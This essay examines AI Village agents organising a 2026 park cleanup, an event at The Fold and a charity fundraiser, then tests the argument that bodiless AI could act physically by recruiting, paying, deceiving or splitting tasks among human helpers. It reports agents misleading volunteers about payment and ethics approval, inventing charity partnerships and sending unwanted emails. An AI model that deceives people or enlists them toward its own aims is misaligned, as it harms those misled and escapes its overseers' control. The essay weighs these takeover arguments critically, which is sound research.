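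Mission Dolores had only three volunteers by Thursday, compared with six for Devoe Park, and the San Francisco parks department had replied that it needed three to four weeks' notice. The agents postponed the Mission Dolores cleanup and focused on the one in the Bronx. When they faced a similar obstacle in June 2025, Binksmith resolved it by telling them to use a park without a permit. This time they changed the plan themselves, although having a second park made that much easier. AI Digest does not mention whether they asked New York's parks department for permission.

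By Friday, 13 people had signed up, ten for Devoe Park and three for Mission Dolores. The volunteers did much of the final coordination themselves, using a GitHub discussion page to confirm who was coming. There, bearsharktopus-dev joked that the robots still had to work out that everyone was coming on Saturday at noon. The agents sent confirmation emails, but filters quarantined many.

The cleanup on Saturday 14 February probably took place. According to AI Digest's summary of the following week, the agents' records listed Mission Dolores as cancelled and added a set of "Devoe metrics". The agents also published a toolkit for other organisers, which they said was based on "real experience" from the Devoe Park cleanup. None of this shows how many people came or how much rubbish they collected. The summary is also not fully reliable, because it attributes the cancelled calendar entry for Mission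 Dolores to *Resonance*, which had taken place in the same park the year before. The best available figure for Devoe Park is therefore ten sign-ups, though the turnout could have been lower or higher.

AI Digest concludes that people may respond better when they choose to join than when agents formally ask them. The cleanup fits this idea, but the people who joined had come across the project online and already found it interesting, while it is unclear who saw the formal requests.

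### Six days to fill a hall

On Monday 8 June 2026 the operators asked some of the agents to organise an event in San Francisco that people could attend. By then the Village had split into two chat rooms, one for the most capable model from each leading company plus the best openly available model, and one for the rest. The operators gave the event to the first room, whose members were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, joined them on Tuesday.

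Before Schiavo, whom AI Digest had assigned to help them, had greeted the agents, they merged GPT-5.5's proposal for a "Human × AI Field Day" with Claude Opus 4.8's for a showcase and meetup. Schiavo then offered them The Fold, which has room for about 150 people, or Vivarium, which has room for about 300, and they unanimously chose The Fold. She signed the rental agreement, and by mid-afternoon someone had paid for the hall and the event had a sign-up page on Partiful (AI Digest, 2026). A text-message check had stopped o3 on the same website a year earlier. AI Digest does not say who set up the page this time, who paid for the hall or how much it cost.

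The agents therefore skipped the venue search, which had been the largest part of the 2025 project. They spent the week planning the evening's schedule and food, making signs and flyers, and building web tools for the guests. One tool, Prompt Relay, was a game that a table of guests played on one phone. Claude Fable 5 built another, the Artifact Wall, at Schiavo's suggestion. It displayed guests' haikus and mock headlines on a projected page.

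The 2026 agents checked their work far better than the 2025 agents had. On Monday, Claude Opus 4.8 caught a mistake in the address, 29th Street instead of 26th, before it reached the flyers. The next day, Claude Fable 5 went through all the materials as Sam, an invented guest who was shy, had no technical knowledge and would not ask for help. It found a station where Sam would get stuck, a sign with outdated times and a broken web page, and the group fixed them the same day.

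Schiavo asked the agents to remove their duplicate documents, and they cut the collection down to a single operating guide. She also got them to reverse a decision against printing QR codes. She made images, shopped at Costco and took the printing to FedEx when her own printer broke. On Friday she went to The Fold to test the Wi-Fi, microphones, projector and web tools in the room where guests would use them.

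AI Digest also promoted the event in its newsletter on Monday night. By Tuesday, 37 people had signed up. The number passed 50 later that day and eventually exceeded 70.

### The evening at The Fold

Claude Fable 5 missed the event because Anthropic had suspended all access to the model under a US export control directive. The operators told the other agents on the day of the event. Schiavo had two friends, Aimee and Noah, to help with the demonstrations and games. At 7:14 pm on 13 June she asked the agents to put instructions for running the show at the top of her to-do list, and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote them.

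Binksmith had given the agents a command that turned a chat message into speech, so they could now speak in the room and welcome the guests themselves. Schiavo gave Claude Opus 4.8 its cue at 7:30, but the agent was condensing its memory and took 69 seconds to respond. The agents then delivered their lines without the speech command and had to repeat them. Schiavo had to call on Kimi K2.6 twice before it gave the fourth line.

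In the next demonstration, GPT-5.5 started before Claude Opus 4.8 could introduce the format, and Kimi K2.6 went silent when its turn came. Schiavo called it again and then suggested that the others improvise. Claude Opus 4.8 told the audience that Kimi's answer would remain "a happy mystery".

The agents had rehearsed this demonstration on Thursday in under two and a half minutes, without a collision. A rehearsal that short could easily miss the problem, because an agent can pause to condense its memory at any point in a conversation. Kimi K2.6 later reported that it had begun condensing its memory in the middle of the demonstration, and proposed never doing so during a live slot. The operators could also have prevented some of the silences by postponing memory work for the evening, so the scaffold was partly at fault.

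The best-known moment came when an attendee called Toshi held a coat hanger up to the camera and asked the agents what it was. Gemini 3.5 Flash said it was a utility knife, GPT-5.5 said cloth or a strap, and Claude Opus 4.8 said a blank white rectangle. The image may have been poor, since one agent complained afterwards that they were "narrating into a keyhole". That could explain the wrong answers, but not why all three gave them confidently and without mentioning any trouble seeing the object.

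Toshi also complained that the evening felt like a generic "AI creativity lab". Claude Opus 4.8 replied that the agents had designed everything to be safe because they could not see the room and were afraid of failing in front of people. AI Digest treats this as genuine self-disclosure, but a language model can produce a plausible explanation of its behaviour without access to the real causes. Not being able to see the room is a believable reason for the safe design, whether or not the agents were afraid.

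Fifteen people attended. They submitted 13 pieces to the Artifact Wall, asked the agents about memory and friendship, and ate a cake on which the bakery had misspelled "Field Day" as "Feild Day". The agents in the other chat room were not taking part in the event. Their goal was to surprise each other, and they had meanwhile produced a gallery of 253 web pages, much of it about the event.

The Fold may have been the last gathering of this kind in 2026. The latest month mentioned in AI Digest's list of posts is July 2026, and no title in the list is about a later gathering. But no title is about The Fold or the park cleanup either, so the list is weak evidence about the goals the agents received in the second half of the year.

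### Comparing the two events

The 2025 column below follows the accounts by AI Village and AI Digest, and the 2026 column AI Digest's account of The Fold.

| | 18 June 2025, Dolores Park | 13 June 2026, The Fold |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with GPT-4.1 and o4-mini earlier | Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.6, with Claude Fable 5 until the day itself |
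| Time to prepare | 33 days, with 48 hours of running time | Six days, including the day of the event |
| Chat access | Open to viewers | Closed to viewers |
| Money | None | Enough for a hall, printing and a cake; amount and source unclear |
| Venue | A public park, after a failed search for a free room | A hall for about 150, one of two that Schiavo offered |
| Human labour | A volunteer host whom the agents found, a streamer from the operators, and advice from viewers | Schiavo from the first day, for the rental, shopping, printing, testing and running the evening, with at least two helpers |
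| Sign-ups | Eight known two days before | More than 70 |
| Attendance | 23 | 15 |

Stronger agents with more money and an experienced organiser drew a smaller audience, but the numbers are too small to show that they were worse at organising events. If two events had the same expected attendance and 38 guests between them, chance alone would produce a gap of at least eight about a quarter of the time. This assumes that guests decide independently. Friends often come together, which makes large gaps more likely.

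Attendance also depends on how much people want to come, which the agents only partly controlled. The Dolores Park gathering seemed to be the first event of its kind. By June 2026 the idea was no longer new, and AI agents had become familiar at work. Schiavo also knew most of the 2025 audience, so one person's social circle could account for much of the difference between 23 and 15 attendees.

Sign-ups are no better as a measure. The rise from eight to more than 70 is weak evidence of better publicity, because AI Digest's newsletter contributed to the second figure and the first comes from a form that the public could not open for part of the campaign. Signing up on Partiful also takes little effort and commits nobody to attending. Only about one in five of those who signed up came to The Fold, or fewer if some of the 15 attendees had not signed up.

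The agents' preparation is more informative. In 2026 they caught a wrong address before printing it, tested their materials and rehearsed, and AI Digest's account mentions no invented budget, phone or guest list. This is good evidence that they had improved at planning and checking. It doesn't show whether they could have found a venue, which the 2025 agents had failed to do, because Schiavo and AI Digest handled that part. Most of the extra human labour replaced work the agents would otherwise have had to do, and it was arranged in advance. To test whether the agents had become better at finding a room, AI Digest would have had to give them $0 and no organiser, or give the 2025 agents a hall.

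### The fundraiser repeated

AI Digest came closer to a fair comparison when it repeated the Village's first goal, raising money for charity. In spring 2026, newer agents worked for about as many hours as the first agents had the year before. They raised $510 for Doctors Without Borders from 17 donors, about a quarter of the first agents' $1,984.

By most other measures they did more. They built a campaign site of 29 pages, two videos and two games, according to AI Digest. For weeks they believed they had already beaten the previous year's total, which they took to be $232, the amount on a single donation page. Binksmith corrected them on 14 April. When GPT-5.4 assumed it could not open a YouTube channel, the agents' most useful outside supporter, who went by Minuteandone, told it that it could. Minuteandone also reported broken links and objected that a thank-you letter generator was misleading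 because the letters did not come from the agents.

Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, attributes the lower total mainly to a loss of public interest. Most donations in 2025 came from people watching the agents. Viewers could no longer join in because the chat was closed, and an AI-run fundraiser was no longer a novelty. She considers it obvious that the 2025 models were not better fundraisers.

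Her explanation, a lack of novelty, is plausible. It may be why GPT-5.4 had barely ten followers on Twitter, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet had gathered hundreds the year before. But it doesn't explain the agents' poor choice of audience. They asked for money in places with hardly any people, and aimed most of their promotion at other AI agents, on social networks built for such agents. On one small blogging platform, Claude Opus had written 187,270 of the 187,460 comments.

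The restrictions on outreach may explain some of it. In *$320 Raised for MSF! An Update from the AI Village*, gemini-3-1-pro (2026) wrote on a site for programmers that the agents worked under a "strict rule" against unsolicited outreach to people. The operators were slow to approve requests, but the agents needed no permission to write to other AI systems. They had also just spent a week talking to outside agents for a different goal. Other AI systems were therefore the easiest audience to reach, though few could have had money to give.

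## Whether the event shows that software can act in the physical world

The Village's agents depended on people for every physical task. A common objection to warnings about dangerous AI is based on this dependence. It holds that a program has no body, so it can do nothing physical unless people choose to build machines for it or act on its behalf. The reading in Dolores Park has become part of that argument because a volunteer went there at the agents' request.

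### Two versions of the objection

In *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race* (Noahpinion, 2023), the economics blogger Noah Smith wrote of language models that "all they do is talk", and only when a person prompts them. He said a model could tell a person to do something but could not tell a robot to. He accepted that a model might talk people into destructive acts, but cults and despots already do that, so he thought societies should protect their weapons against human folly in general. He also expected an AI to make smaller bad requests before a disastrous one, which would put people on their guard.

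Part of this was out of date by June 2025. The Village's agents operated computers and chose one action after another without waiting for a person to prompt them. Smith's view has also changed. In *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth* (2026), he wrote that AI has put humanity's destiny mostly out of human hands. He discussed how agentic AI contributed to his position in a later interview with the podcaster Liron Shapira.

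In May 2023, the journalist Timothy B. Lee made a narrower case that has held up better, in Understanding AI's *The AI safety debate is focusing on the wrong threats*. He allowed that an AI might trick some gullible people into sending it money or sharing secrets, but argued that large physical projects need far more help. The physicist Leo Szilard realised in 1939 that an atomic bomb was possible, yet building one took tens of thousands of people and billions of dollars, and Szilard did not get to decide how to use it. Lee argued that a hostile AI would need people willing to work for it for months or years while hiding this from their friends and families. People tend to trust old friends, people like themselves and people they meet face to face, and an AI has none of these advantages.

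Taken literally, the general objection still holds after the Dolores Park event, because people did every physical thing there and chose to do it. But the same is true when a human planner organises a wedding by email, and nobody concludes that the planner cannot affect the physical world. The important question is how easily software can get people to agree, and to what. Lee's argument is about this question, and one event is little evidence for or against it.

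### The reply

Holden Karnofsky gave a standard reply in his 2022 Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, where he wrote that AIs without bodies could recruit human allies, operate robots remotely and earn money. He asked readers to imagine a huge population of highly skilled people on another planet who could contact Earth only through the internet, and argued that they would still be dangerous if they were hostile.

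Karnofsky wrote about hypothetical systems that could do any job a person can do remotely, running in hundreds of millions of copies. He called his more detailed scenarios "necessarily speculative". The four agents of June 2025 were far less capable and had trouble pasting a link. At most, their event tests one part of his reply, that such systems could recruit people.

The reply also appears in *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that an AI could get people to help it by paying, blackmailing or tricking them, or just by asking. They cite the "interactive storytelling event" as an early example of AIs physically coordinating groups of people, but do not mention the operators' part in it.

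For the event to support the reply fully, four premises would have to hold:

1. Software can reach strangers.
2. Some of those strangers will agree to help.
3. What they do adds up to the result wanted.
4. No operator needs to arrange it.

### Testing the premises

The event supports the claim that software can reach some strangers. Schiavo had not heard of the gathering until she saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet's public post, and a day later she was in the park with a laptop and a satellite terminal. But she was unusually easy to reach because she worked on the moral status of AI and was vaguely aware of the Village. When later agents formally asked for people to help clean two parks, nobody answered, so the agents could not always reach the people they needed.

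Schiavo and two people from the sign-up form agreed to host, which establishes the second premise. Schiavo agreed mainly out of curiosity, but she also hoped to set a precedent for cooperation between people and AI and to learn about what she calls model psychology. She kept her own judgement, however, which made her much less obedient than a robot arm. When she offered to shop for the second gathering, she reserved the right to refuse absurd requests.

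The third premise holds only in part. People met, heard the story and voted on it, but 23 came instead of 100. The agents' plan also had gaps, which Schiavo was able to fill without being asked because she understood what the evening was for. Most importantly, she brought an internet connection.

The agents failed to order pizza, but some arrived by coincidence. Anyone who checked only whether the result matched the goal would have credited the agents with the delivery, so judging whether software can act in the physical world also requires checking what caused the result.

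The agents could not easily check results for themselves either. In 2025, they relied on people in the park to tell them that a slide made no sense and that they had not ordered the pizza. A year later they had a camera in the room, but one agent still asked for "a real way to perceive the room" in the feedback that AI Digest collected afterwards. Software that acts through people therefore depends on them both to do the task and to report honestly what happened.

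The fourth premise is the weakest because it does not hold for the event as a whole. An operator ended the venue search with a steering message. The operators also scheduled an evening session and, as AI Digest acknowledges, supplied the person who ran the stream. The premise holds only for finding a host, which the operators left to the agents. No operator arranged for Schiavo to come.

The viewers' help is harder to classify. They were not operators, and an agent attracting free advice from the public roughly matches the prediction in the reply. But the viewers were there because AI Digest had built a website for watching the agents and had drawn an audience to it.

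This weakness matters most if the fear is that software will pursue its own aims, because the fourth premise is then essential. It matters much less if a person with bad intentions is running the software, because that person can do the operator's part. Lee expected AIs built by criminals and hostile governments to behave badly because they would serve their creators' goals.

### From a harmless request to a harmful one

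The people in Dolores Park knew they were helping AI agents. The request was harmless and public, and many of those who came were curious to see what would happen. At least some of these conditions would be missing if the request were harmful, hidden or costly.

Most of the reasons Schiavo gave for agreeing would not apply to a harmful request. Her argument for setting a precedent was about small favours that benefit both sides, so it is not a reason to help with anything dangerous.

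Refusals also matter more when a request is harmful, because someone who refuses may report it. The people who ignored Claude's tweet did the agents no damage, so a single willing reader was enough. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in 1,000 would agree to a harmful request and one in 100 would report it. There would be ten reports for every acceptance, and the chance of finding a helper before anyone reported the request would be one in 11. This is a version of Smith's point about people being on their guard, which is still persuasive even though his description of language models is not.

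If the agents had worked in secret, they would have lost much of what made the event work. They found their host through a public post, viewers corrected them in an open chat, and Schiavo could ask publicly for help with the slides.

It is less clear whether curiosity will lead people to spend time or money. One person said they had flown in from Texas, so it can be enough for someone to pay for a flight. Schiavo gave up an evening and later offered to buy a cake. But these people chose what to spend, and curiosity is an unreliable motive. Once such events were less of a novelty, most of the people who signed up for the one at The Fold did not attend.

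There is some evidence against Lee's claim that software could not inspire loyalty. If Anyone Builds It recalls that when OpenAI turned off GPT-4o, a model known for flattering its users, so many of them demanded it back that some of the company's researchers were surprised. The model had not been trying to recruit supporters. This shows that many people can become attached to a language model, but not that they would work for it in secret, since complaining to a company in public is lawful and takes a few minutes.

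### Paying people

One answer to these doubts is that helpers need not be curious or sympathetic if somebody pays them. The Village's event provides no evidence for this because the agents had no money, but by 2026 there was evidence elsewhere. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) examines RentAHuman, a marketplace that opened that February so that AI agents could hire people for physical tasks. Within two weeks, the platform reported 539,000 registered workers in more than 100 countries. It now advertises over 787,000 profiles and suggests jobs such as collecting a package or inspecting a storefront.

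These are the company's own figures, and a person with a profile has not necessarily completed a job. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of research on agents, reports that early measurements of the marketplace showed that software was using it and that some kinds of abuse were occurring. The survey cautions that researchers need to repeat the measurements on other platforms and over a longer period before drawing general conclusions about how common either is.

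People built this marketplace, so the literal objection still applies. But they built it once, for any agent that can pay, and nobody has to arrange each job for the agent. This makes the fourth premise more plausible than it was in Dolores Park. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues further that an agent that hires people gains all their physical abilities, and with them the capacity to commit physical crimes. This is an argument about what could happen. A paid worker can still refuse a job or report it, and ordinary errands on a website do not show how many workers would accept a harmful one.

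### Misleading people

The Village provides good evidence that agents give people false information. According to Tekofsky, when agents were recruiting volunteers for an experiment in 2025, the operators had to stop them from unintentionally misleading participants about payment and ethics board approval. The volunteers might have acted on what they read, so this case is closer to the danger than most of the Village's falsehoods.

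There is much less evidence that such falsehoods got people to do something physical that the agents wanted. For example, Schiavo did not believe o3 when it told her it had a phone. False information can also stop the agents from achieving their goal, as the wrong address for Devoe Park nearly did in February 2026.

*If Anyone Builds It* gives an example that seems stronger, in which a language model caused hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that did not exist. By this account, though, the model wasn't trying to gather a crowd. The case suggests that people will travel because of a false announcement, as they did before AI. It would be different if an agent deliberately deceived people to reach a physical goal, and the Village has not produced a clear case of that.

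### Needing less guidance

In the Q&A accompanying AI Digest's review of 2025, Tekofsky answers a question about whether agents are useful or dangerous only when paired with humans. She says that people's involvement helped with the early goals, but that the agents worked almost autonomously once viewers could no longer write to them. They built and promoted working websites, and they also sent unwanted emails and invented partnerships with charities without being prompted. She expects unsupervised agents to accomplish more as they improve.

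This is good evidence that agents can be useful, and a nuisance, without people guiding them. But her examples are websites and emails, which an agent can produce without anyone having to go anywhere, and the last part of her answer is a prediction.

The best evidence that the agents can act in the physical world is the Devoe Park cleanup, which probably took place. No operator chose the park or found the volunteers, though the volunteers did much of the final coordination themselves. The event at The Fold is weaker evidence of independence. Schiavo did much of the physical work, and during the evening an automated system had to prompt two agents that kept pausing. AI Digest describes the agents as working "almost entirely autonomously" after the opening message, but that can only refer to how much direction the operators gave them. The agents needed less correction than a year earlier, but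 at least as much human labour.

### Helpers who do not know the aim

Lee's loyal conspirators would be unnecessary if each person did a small, innocent-looking task without knowing what it was for. To guard against this, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends that marketplaces check how harmless-looking tasks might combine, instead of judging each one separately. Workers in large organisations often contribute to results they don't understand. But the evidence from the Village and the marketplace does not show that an AI agent could organise people this way for a harmful purpose without a person directing it.

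The Village's experience suggests one reason why it would be difficult for agents to rely on helpers who do not know the agents' aim. Such helpers cannot fix a flawed plan, so the plan has to be right from the start. Schiavo could get the faulty slides fixed in June 2025 because she knew what the agents were trying to do.

Newer agents seem better at writing for people who know little, as Claude Fable 5's check of the materials for The Fold suggests, and this weakens the practical obstacle. But the agents still relied on Schiavo, who knew the whole plan, to test everything in the hall beforehand.
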